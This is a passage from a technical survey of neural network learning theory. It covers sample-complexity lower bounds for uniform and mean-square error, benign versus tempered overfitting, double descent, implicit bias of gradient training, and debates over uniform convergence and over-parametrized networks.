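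The difference arises because a network with few weights can be zero on almost the whole cube and rise in one small corner of it, which a polynomial with few coefficients cannot do.

### Mean square error

A narrow bump does little damage to the population error. If it has height $h$ and fills about a $1/N$ share of the cube, its root-mean-square size is of order $h/\sqrt N$. This adds 1/2 to the exponent. More generally, one can measure the error by $\bigl(\int |f - g|^p\,dx\bigr)^{1/p}$, which is the root-mean-square error for $p = 2$ and approaches the uniform error as $p$ grows. Grohs, Lanthaler and Trautner, in *Theory-to-Practice Gap for Neural Networks and Neural Operators*, proved that the exponent is then at most

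$$\frac1p + \frac1d\cdot\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\gamma}.$$

For $p = 2$, the original paper by Grohs and Voigtlaender showed only that the exponent is at most 3/2. With ten inputs, the new upper limit is 0.6. Grohs and Voigtlaender also proved that some algorithm reaches an exponent of at least $1/(2 + 2/\alpha)$, which approaches 1/2 as $\alpha$ grows. For large $\alpha$ and ten inputs, halving the guaranteed root-mean-square error therefore takes between about three and four times as many samples. Halving the uniform error takes far more. For root-mean-square error, the factor does not rise above about four in higher dimensions.

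But the rate is still slow compared with the approximation rate. For $\alpha = 10$, doubling the number of weights divides the guaranteed approximation error by 1,024, while doubling the number of samples, again with ten inputs, divides the guaranteed root-mean-square error by at most about 1.5 in the long run.

The newer proof replaces a combination of many bumps with a single bump at a random place. Around each sample point, draw a cube of side $\tfrac12N^{-1/d}$. Together these cubes have a volume of at most

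$$N\cdot\bigl(\tfrac12N^{-1/d}\bigr)^d = 2^{-d} \le \tfrac12,$$

so with probability at least one half, a random centre lies outside all of them and leaves room for a bump of width proportional to $N^{-1/d}$. Whether the exponent can really exceed $1/p$ is an open question.

The exponent 1/2 is also the rate at which the average of $N$ random draws approaches its expected value. Grohs and Voigtlaender studied whether this rate can be improved when estimating only the integral of a target in $U^\alpha$. For large $\alpha$, some randomised algorithms nearly reach an exponent of 1, and none can exceed 2.

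In operator learning, the input is itself a function, such as the temperature along a rod at the start of a simulation. Grohs, Lanthaler and Trautner consider networks that first turn the input function into a list of numbers. If the input functions vary independently in infinitely many directions, the bump argument works for every $d$, so the $1/d$ term disappears and the exponent is at most $1/p$. For uniform error, no positive exponent is possible. The result covers two popular designs, deep operator networks and Fourier neural operators.

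### How many samples, in numbers?

An exponent describes only what happens when $N$ is large. With ten inputs, three layers and $\alpha = 2$, the bumps that Grohs and Voigtlaender construct are less than 0.000007 high, so their proof gives no lower bound on the number of samples needed to reach an error larger than that.

Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022), in *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable*, therefore derived explicit numbers for a simpler class, in which the target is itself a ReLU network of known architecture. If it has $L$ layers of width up to $3d$ and weights of size at most $c$, any algorithm that guarantees a uniform error of 1/1024 needs at least

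$$N \ge 2^d\,c^{dL}\,(3d)^{d(L-2)}$$

samples. For ten inputs, three layers and $c = 1$, the network has 1,291 weights and the bound is $60^{10}$, or about $6\times10^{17}$ samples. The algorithm may choose each point after seeing the values at earlier ones. That does not help, because a hidden bump returns only zeros and so gives no hint where to look next.

This accuracy is demanding, since the outputs of such networks can reach almost 10,000. For an error of 0.01, the same theorem requires about 48 million samples, and for errors above 0.06 it requires none. If the error is instead measured as a root mean square, standard learning theory guarantees a given accuracy with a number of samples that grows only like a power of $d$.

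Berner and colleagues also looked for hidden bumps in practice. They drew 40 networks with random weights as targets, for one and for three inputs, and trained other networks on 100 to 100,000 exact values, in 8,640 runs. The uniform errors were clearly larger than the average errors, and with one input the uniform errors seemed to stop improving as the sample grew. For the hardest target at 100 samples, the uniform error was 0.0027, compared with a root-mean-square error of 0.00039, because the target had spikes between the sample points. So random networks can have such spikes without anyone building them in, though this was the worst of 40 targets.

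### Which targets escape?

All these bounds are worst-case: they show that every algorithm does badly on some function in the class. Berner and colleagues leave open whether such functions are typical. The bounds have also been proved only for networks with at least two hidden layers, and Grohs and Voigtlaender do not know whether they hold for one.

The theorems assume exact function values, but noise cannot make the problem easier, because an algorithm with exact values could add the noise itself. Grohs and Voigtlaender note that limiting the size of the weights by weight decay does not remove the gap either. The gap is also not specific to the ReLU. Abdeljawad and Grohs (2023), in *Sampling Complexity of Deep Approximation Spaces*, proved a similar result for the activation function $\max(0,x)^2$ and networks with at least five layers. Their bounds are looser. As $\alpha$ grows, the bounds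 only show that the best exponent for uniform error is between $1/d$ and $8/d$, so the curse of dimensionality is certain only when $d$ is well above 8.

Grohs and Voigtlaender conclude that their results "disqualify" deep learning for problems that need high uniform accuracy, at least if nothing is known about the target except that networks approximate it well. This condition matters because the lower bounds apply to every method that uses point values, so on this class no classical method does better than the best algorithm for training networks. Classical methods have an advantage when the user knows more about the target, but networks can use that knowledge too.

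The extra knowledge helps if it excludes narrow bumps. An analytic function that is zero on even a small region is zero on the whole cube, so an analytic target cannot be a bump confined to one cell. This is why compressed sensing could succeed on Adcock and Dexter's smooth function. Berner and colleagues add polynomials with few terms and certain classes of functions built from kernels, for which the approximation rates carry over to samples even in uniform error. They also point out that networks built using such knowledge may look unlike those used in practice. For instance, if polynomials approximate the target well, one can fit a polynomial and then translate it into a network, but most of the network's weights are then fixed in advance. Smoothness and compositional structure similarly give faster rates for the population error.

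Another useful restriction is that the target depends on its $d$ inputs only through a few weighted sums of them. Such a function stays constant in every direction that leaves those sums unchanged, so it is nonzero along a long ridge rather than in one small cube, and a random sample is far more likely to hit the ridge. *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit* (2025) proves that networks can learn typical targets of this kind from a number of samples that grows only slightly faster than $d$, which is close to the fewest any method could use.

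## Why do networks that fit their training data exactly often predict well?

Exact fits to the same sample can predict well or badly, but the networks that Zhang and colleagues trained on the true CIFAR-10 labels all predicted far better than chance. Universal approximation cannot explain this, because the same theorems guarantee that both kinds of fit exist. How well a network predicts depends on which exact fit the training algorithm returns and, when the labels contain noise, on how much fitting that noise harms its predictions.

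### What it costs to copy the noise

In the noisy version of the sine example, joining neighbouring points by straight lines added two thirds of the noise level $\sigma^2$ to the population error. A fraction $t$ of the way across a gap, the line averages two noisy values with weights $1-t$ and $t$, so its noise has variance $\bigl((1-t)^2 + t^2\bigr)\sigma^2$. A new input is equally likely to fall anywhere within its gap, and the mean of $(1-t)^2 + t^2$ over $t$ from 0 to 1 is 2/3. This result does not depend on the lengths of the gaps, so it also holds for randomly placed inputs.

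Other exact fits cost more or less:

- Copying the output of the nearest sample input adds the full $\sigma^2$, because each prediction contains the noise of one point.
- The polynomial of degree $n-1$ through all the points amplifies the noise without limit. With 21 evenly spaced inputs, halfway between the first two, it multiplies the noise at the middle point by about 1,200.
- A weighted average of all the outputs, with weights $1/|x - x_i|$, also passes through every point, because the weight of $x_i$ becomes infinite there. Elsewhere the noise of many points averages out. The share of $\sigma^2$ that remains is roughly $1/\ln n$, which is still about 7 percent at a million points.

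Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, classify learning methods by how their population error changes as the sample grows. Overfitting is benign if the error approaches the lowest possible value, tempered if it approaches a higher finite value, and catastrophic if it grows without bound or, in classification, if predictions become no better than guessing. The weighted average is benign, the straight lines and nearest-neighbour copying are tempered, and the polynomial is catastrophic.

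All exact fits to a dataset memorise the same amount of information, which *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) calculates as the number of points times the conditional entropy of the label (the average information in a label once the input is known). If 10 percent of 50,000 binary labels are flipped at random, the amount is about 23,000 bits. A benign fit stores this noise but its predictions at new inputs do not reflect it, while a tempered fit's predictions reflect a fixed fraction of it.

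### Room for the noise

Linear regression shows how a model can fit noise with little harm to its predictions. Suppose $y_i = \theta x_i + \xi_i$, where $x_i$ has variance 1 and $\xi_i$ is noise, and the learner also has $D$ extra features unrelated to the output, each with a small variance $s^2$. If $D$ is much larger than the sample size $n$, many weight vectors fit the sample exactly, and the learner uses the shortest one.

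With so many extra features, the feature lists of different points are nearly perpendicular, and each has a squared length of about $Ds^2$. If the useful feature has weight $w$, fitting the remaining errors $y_i - wx_i$ takes extra weights of squared length about $\sum_i (y_i - wx_i)^2/(Ds^2)$. The shortest exact fit therefore minimises

$$w^2 + \frac{1}{Ds^2}\sum_{i=1}^n (y_i - w x_i)^2.$$

This is ordinary regression on the useful feature with weight decay of strength $Ds^2$. At a fresh input, the extra weights add a random error of variance about $n\sigma^2/D$. The excess error is then about

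$$\sigma^2\Bigl(\frac1n + \frac nD\Bigr),$$

plus a small term because weight decay shrinks $w$ slightly. With 100 points and 10,000 extra features of standard deviation 0.01, the fit reproduces all the noise in the sample, but its excess error is only about 2 percent of the noise level.

In 2020 Peter Bartlett and colleagues proved a general version for the shortest exact fit. Let $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$ be the variances of the inputs along their principal directions. Let $k$ be the smallest number for which the variances after the $k$-th add up to at least a constant times $n\lambda_{k+1}$. The noise then costs on the order of

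$$\sigma^2\Bigl(\frac kn + \frac{n}{D_k}\Bigr), \qquad D_k = \frac{\bigl(\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i\bigr)^2}{\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i^2}.$$

Overfitting is benign only if there are far fewer than $n$ strong directions and the effective number $D_k$ of faint directions is much larger than $n$. In the example, $k = 1$ and $D_k = D$.

This is easiest to satisfy if the number of inputs grows faster than the sample. In practice the number of inputs usually stays fixed while the sample grows, and Mallinar and colleagues studied that case for kernel regression. A kernel splits functions into fixed patterns with strengths $\lambda_i$. In an approximation from statistical physics, an exact fit recovers a share $q_i = \lambda_i/(\lambda_i + \kappa)$ of pattern $i$, where $\kappa$ makes the shares add up to $n$. For large $n$, the population error is the noise level times

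$$\frac{n}{n - \sum_i q_i^2}.$$

Suppose $\lambda_i = i^{-\alpha}$ with $\alpha > 1$. Replacing the sums by integrals turns $\sum q_i$ into $C\int_0^\infty \frac{du}{1+u^\alpha}$ and $\sum q_i^2$ into $C\int_0^\infty\frac{du}{(1+u^\alpha)^2}$, with the same constant $C$. Since $u/(1+u^\alpha)$ is zero at $u=0$ and tends to zero as $u\to\infty$, its derivative integrates to zero, so the second integral is $1 - 1/\alpha$ times the first. Because $\sum q_i = n$, this gives $\sum q_i^2 = (1-1/\alpha)\,n$, and the population error tends to $\alpha\sigma^2$. Overfitting is therefore tempered for a power law, but it is catastrophic for the Gaussian kernel, whose strengths fall faster than any power.

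For the Laplace kernel $e^{-|x-z|}$ and the neural tangent kernel of ReLU networks, $\alpha = 1 + 1/d$ on $d$-dimensional data, so the predicted excess is $\sigma^2/d$, which is a tenth of the noise level in ten dimensions. In one dimension the predicted excess is $\sigma^2$, but the Laplace kernel approaches the straight-line fit, whose excess is only $\tfrac23\sigma^2$. The approximation treats the patterns as Gaussian random variables, so here it gives the right category but the wrong constant.

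### Trained networks on noisy labels

Mallinar and colleagues trained wide residual networks to tell animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10 images, after flipping a share of the training labels. The networks fitted the sample exactly, and their error on correctly labelled test images rose with the share of flipped labels. As the sample grew, the plot of error against that share approached a line of slope about one instead of falling to zero. Copying the label of the nearest training point gives the same slope when the classes are well separated, because a fraction $p$ of flipped labels then produces a fraction $p$ of wrong predictions. A network that behaves this way can do well on a benchmark whose labels are mostly correct, because it has few wrong labels to copy.

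Even a constant target gave tempered overfitting. A three-layer network, trained to zero error on points of a sphere whose labels were all 1 apart from a few random flips, did not learn the constant function. Because the samples are finite, these experiments suggest the limiting behavior as the sample grows but cannot establish it. Theorems that prove near-optimal prediction for exact fits by networks with one hidden layer often require more input dimensions than points. For example, a 2022 theorem by Frei and colleagues assumes that the number of points $n$ is at most of order $d$, the input dimension.

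Residual networks trained to tell the digits 0 and 1 apart in street photographs approached zero test error as the sample grew if training stopped at the best moment, even though some training labels had been flipped. When the same networks were trained to fit the data exactly, their overfitting was tempered, meaning that their test error leveled off above zero but below that of random guessing.

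### Double descent

In the classical picture, the population error first falls and then rises as a model grows. Mikhail Belkin and colleagues showed in 2019 that it can fall again. They trained networks with one hidden layer on 4,000 MNIST digits in ten classes. The test error peaked near 40,000 weights (the number of points times the number of classes), where the networks could just fit the sample, and fell with more weights. In 2020 Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues found the same pattern in residual networks of increasing width, trained for 4,000 passes through CIFAR-10 with 15 percent of the labels randomised. They also found that the error could fall, rise and fall again during a single training run.

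Linear regression reproduces the peak exactly. Suppose all $n$ outputs are pure noise, so the best prediction is 0, and fit them with $p$ independent standard normal features, taking the shortest exact fit when there are several. The expected excess error is

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{p}{n-p-1}\quad (p \le n-2), \qquad \sigma^2\,\frac{n}{p-n-1}\quad (p \ge n+2).$$

For $n = 100$:

| Features | Excess error, as a multiple of $\sigma^2$ |
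|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 |
| 50 | 1.02 |
| 90 | 10 |
| 98 | 98 |
| 102 | 100 |
| 110 | 11 |
| 200 | 1.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 |

When $p$ is close to $n$, only one weight vector or a narrow family of them fits, and the linear system is nearly singular, so fitting even small noise takes huge weights. With many more features than points, many weight vectors fit, and the shortest one has small weights. The first descent is missing from the table because it comes from falling approximation error, which is zero here. Weight decay limits the peak. Adding 100 times the sum of squared weights to the sum of squared errors keeps the excess at or below $\tfrac14\sigma^2$ for every $p$, though the fit is then no longer exact.

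Later accounts have made double descent look less specific to deep learning. Wilson traces it to work by Manfred Opper and colleagues in 1989 and notes that Belkin's paper also found it in random forests and random-feature models. He also argues that the number of weights is a poor measure of complexity. For a residual network on CIFAR-100, the test loss in the second descent followed the effective dimension, which counts the directions in weight space that the data determine sharply. The effective dimension peaked at the width where the network could just fit the sample and fell as the width grew further.

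### Which fits does training prefer?

One proposed answer is that training tends to find solutions with small weights. This has been proved for linear regression. Each gradient step adds a combination of the training inputs to the weight vector, so training that starts from zero stays in the span of those inputs. If the inputs are linearly independent, the span contains exactly one exact fit. Every other exact fit differs from it by a vector perpendicular to all the inputs, so by Pythagoras's theorem every other exact fit is longer.

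Small weights would also rule out the bad fits in the running example. For a ReLU unit, $v^2 + w^2$ is at least $2|vw|$, with equality when the incoming and outgoing weights have the same size. The sum of $|v_jw_j|$ over the units is therefore half the smallest possible sum of squares, leaving out the biases. The three exact fits of the five points compare as follows:

| Exact fit | Sum of $\lvert v_jw_j\rvert$ | Population error |
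|---|---|---|
| Zigzag | 20 | 0.023 |
| Biases halfway between the points | 64 | 0.35 |
| Zigzag plus a bump of height 10 | 660 | 3.94 |

The evidence that gradient descent finds fits with small weights is weaker for networks. Schmidt-Hieber showed in 2020 that in a simplified model of very wide networks, gradient descent converges to a spline, a curve of smoothly joined polynomial pieces, through all the points. This curve fits the noise and is not consistent, so a preference for small weights can prevent very bad predictions without giving the best ones. Small weights aren't necessary either, since some linear models with very large weights also predict well.

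Training also learns slowly varying functions before rapidly varying ones. In the equation that Du and colleagues used, the part of the error along an eigenvector of the kernel matrix with eigenvalue $\lambda$ shrinks like $e^{-\lambda t}$. If the inputs are spread evenly over a $d$-dimensional sphere, the eigenfunctions are waves, and about $k^d$ of them have frequency up to $k$. The $i$-th largest eigenvalue scales as $i^{-(d+1)/d}$, so the eigenvalue for a wave of frequency $k$ scales as $k^{-(d+1)}$. On a circle, where $d=1$, a wave of ten times the frequency takes about 100 times as long to learn. The calculation assumes that the kernel stays fixed during training, as it nearly does in very wide networks.

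An experiment by Mallinar and colleagues fits this account. They trained a network with four hidden layers of 500 ReLU units on points from a four-dimensional sphere, with target outputs equal to 1 plus noise of variance 1. The test error quickly came close to the lowest possible value while the training error was still near the noise level. As the training error then fell below the noise level, the test error rose to a limit that hardly depended on the sample size. A constant has zero frequency and random noise is spread over all frequencies, so stopping early keeps the signal and leaves out most of the noise.

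The preference for slowly varying functions helps only if the target varies slowly. Given the five points, it favours $\sin(2\pi x)$ over $\sin(2\pi x) + 10\sin(4\pi x)$, which is the wrong choice if the second function is the target. Parity functions are analogous to high-frequency waves, since flipping any one bit in the relevant subset changes their sign. Gradient training fails on them when that subset is large.

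The third candidate is flatness. A minimum is flat if small changes in the weights barely raise the training error. Flat solutions need fewer digits per weight, so they have shorter descriptions and get better guarantees from the weighted bound that Wilson uses. He argues that flat solutions also fill a much larger part of weight space than sharp ones, and that the difference grows with network size. He cites experiments in which gradient descent on the full sample did nearly as well as SGD, and even drawing random weights until the training error was low gave competitive predictions. If that holds at larger scales, the algorithm's bias toward certain solutions would matter less than the large volume of good fits.

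The flatness of the training error, measured by its curvature in the weights, cannot be the whole explanation, because different weights can give the same function but different flatness. Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights by 100 and dividing its outgoing weight by 100 leaves every prediction unchanged but makes the training error's curvature in the outgoing weight 10,000 times as large. Wilson concedes that such examples are easy to construct and calls flatness one factor among several.

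### Can uniform convergence explain it?

A uniform convergence bound is useless for a class of networks that can fit random labels, so theorists looked for bounds on smaller classes, such as networks whose weights stay near their starting values. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, tested such bounds on MNIST. They trained networks of depth 5 and width 1,024 by SGD with a batch size of 1, until the networks classified 99 percent of the training points correctly with a margin of at least 10.

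As the number of training points $n$ increased from 128 to 32,768, the test error fell about elevenfold, in proportion to $n^{-0.43}$, while the bounds rose more than fortyfold, growing at least as fast as $n^{0.68}$. The bounds grew because the weights moved further from their starting values on larger samples, even without label noise. The mismatch was smaller with larger batches, so it depends on the training settings.

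Nagarajan and Kolter then proved that in some cases no bound of this kind can work. A simplified version of their linear example goes as follows. Each label $y$ is 1 or −1, and the input consists of a useful number $ay$ and a list $z$ of $D$ normal random numbers with variance $1/D$, so that $z$ has length about 1. One gradient step from zero gives weights proportional to

$$\Bigl(na,\ \sum_{i=1}^n y_iz_i\Bigr).$$

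Let $n = 100$, $D = 10{,}000$ and $a^2 = 1/(2n)$. At a fresh input, the output times the correct label is 0.5 plus a random term with standard deviation 0.1, so the classifier errs about once in 3.5 million inputs. If we replace every $z_i$ in the sample by $-z_i$ and keep the same classifier, it gets all 100 points wrong. The weights contain $y_iz_i$, so the output times the label at each changed point is about 1 lower than at a fresh input, or near −0.5.

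Since $z$ and $-z$ are equally likely, the mirrored sample is as typical as the original. A uniform bound must hold on nearly all samples for every classifier the algorithm produces. One such classifier has a population error of almost zero but an error of 1 on a typical sample, so the bound must be close to 1 and guarantees nothing. This remains true even if the class contains only classifiers that gradient descent returns and that predict well.

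Nagarajan and Kolter observed the same effect in a network with 100,000 hidden units, trained to tell which of two spheres a point lay on. The spheres were in 1,000 dimensions and had radii 1 and 1.1. The network predicted well on fresh points, but when Nagarajan and Kolter moved each training point to the other sphere and swapped its label, the network got every one wrong. Its boundary was simple overall, with small bulges around the training points. *Uniform Convergence, Adversarial Spheres and a Simple Remedy* (2021) re-examined this case using an explicit formula for the trained network.

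Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, replied that one can apply uniform convergence to a stand-in for the trained classifier. In the linear example, the stand-in is the trained classifier with every weight except the first set to zero. It hardly depends on the sample, so its training and population errors are close, and it nearly always agrees with the trained classifier on new inputs. A bound on the stand-in's population error therefore gives one for the trained classifier, even though the trained classifier belongs to no class with a useful uniform bound.

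Wilson's reply in 2025 relies on the weighted bound for networks with short descriptions. For a network with millions of weights, such bounds have certified an error of at most 16.6 percent on CIFAR-10 with 95 percent confidence, and recent versions become tighter as networks grow. The linear example limits what this shows, because the square-root term in the weighted bound limits the gap between training error and true error in both directions. The mirrored sample therefore forces that term to be near 1 for the linear classifier, whose weights record the noise in the sample. The stand-in gets a useful bound because it has a short description.

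The remaining disagreement is partly about what counts as an explanation. Nagarajan and Kolter ask for a bound that applies to the unmodified network SGD produces and depends correctly on width, depth and sample size. Bounds based on description length don't meet this standard when they apply to a compressed copy of the network instead, and Wilson lists why training finds compressible networks as an open question. Nagarajan and Kolter also leave open whether uniform convergence works when training includes explicit weight decay.

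### Two theorems about over-sized networks

*Over-Parametrized Deep Neural Networks Minimizing The Empirical Risk Do Not Generalize Well* (Kohler and Krzyżak, 2020) gives an example in which over-sized networks that minimise the training error predict poorly. The input takes the values $1/n, 2/n, \dots, 1$ with equal probability, and a fair coin sets the label to 1 or −1, so the best prediction is 0 everywhere. When inputs repeat, fitting the data as closely as possible means predicting the average of the labels seen at each value. If a value occurs $k$ times, the mean square of that average is $1/k$. Averaged over all $n$ values, with those missing from the sample counted as 0, this is about 0.48 for large $n$, nearly half the noise variance.

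Their theorem covers any method whose training error comes within $\kappa$ of the minimum. For $n \ge 10$, the method's expected squared distance from the best prediction is at least $1/10 - n\kappa$, minus a small term for unlucky starting weights. They also prove that gradient descent reaches a suitable $\kappa$, but only for enormous networks. With one input and their smallest architecture, the network combines $n^{37}$ smaller ones. The lower bound doesn't depend on the architecture and also applies to a lookup table.

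Yu, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability*, reach the opposite verdict for classification. Suppose a network with one hidden layer of width $m_0$ and all weights between −1 and 1 classifies every input correctly with margin at least $\gamma$. Consider all networks of a larger width $m$ with the same limit on the weights, and take any one that minimises the cross-entropy loss $\ln(1+e^{-yN(x)})$. For ReLU units, with probability $1-\delta$ its accuracy on new inputs is at least

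$$1 - K\left(\frac{m_0}{\gamma m} + \frac{d\,(m_0+\gamma)\sqrt{\ln(4d)}}{\gamma\sqrt n} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}\right)$$

for some constant $K$. Extra width only improves this bound. A wide network can contain $m/m_0$ copies of the small one, which multiplies its margin by $m/m_0$. The minimiser must do at least as well on the sample, so its margins there also grow in proportion to $m$. The usual limit on the gap between training and population behaviour grows in proportion to $m$ too, and the width cancels.

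A network that is too narrow can predict less well. For some distributions with a few outliers, some network of width $m_0$ is 99 percent accurate, but when the sample is large enough, every network of that width that minimises the training loss is at most 60 percent accurate, because fitting the outliers makes it fit the main pattern less well. The minimum sample size also depends on what the network can express. For labels that alternate along $d$ points on the diagonal of the cube, ReLU networks need a width of at least $d/2$ and a sample that grows in proportion to $d$, whereas a single unit with activation $\sin(\pi t)$ can express the same labels.

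The two theorems are compatible because they make different assumptions:

| | Kohler and Krzyżak | Yu and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | fair coin flips | no noise, with a gap between the classes |
| Distribution | changes with the sample size | fixed as the sample grows |
| Loss | squared error | cross-entropy |
| Weights | no limit | between −1 and 1 |
| Measure of success | squared distance from the conditional mean | share of correct labels |

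Noise makes the largest difference. Without it, an exact fit copies no errors from the labels, and the lower bound of Kohler and Krzyżak no longer holds. If the labels are coin flips, the same input can occur with opposite labels, which the other theorem excludes. It also matters that the distribution changes with the sample size $n$. If the input instead has a fixed number $A$ of possible values, each value occurs about $n/A$ times in a large sample, so the noise averages out and the excess error of the exact fit at these values is only about $A/n$.

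The choice of loss affects how well a network predicts even when the data has no noise. Yu and colleagues prove that, for some noise-free distribution, a network can minimise squared error on the sample and still be at most 50 percent accurate. For every sample size, such a minimiser exists with probability 0.99 once the network is wide enough. Squared error is already minimal when the network fits every sample point, whereas cross-entropy keeps falling as the margins grow. With bounded weights, the network has to use most of its units to increase the margins, which leaves fewer units that could cause errors elsewhere.

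Kohler and Krzyżak point out that their result does not rule out exact fits that predict well when the inputs have a density bounded away from zero and infinity. In that setting, *Empirical Risk Minimization in the Interpolating Regime* (Mücke and Steinwart, 2019) proves that some networks with the lowest possible training error achieve the optimal rate of convergence, while others with the same training error are not consistent.
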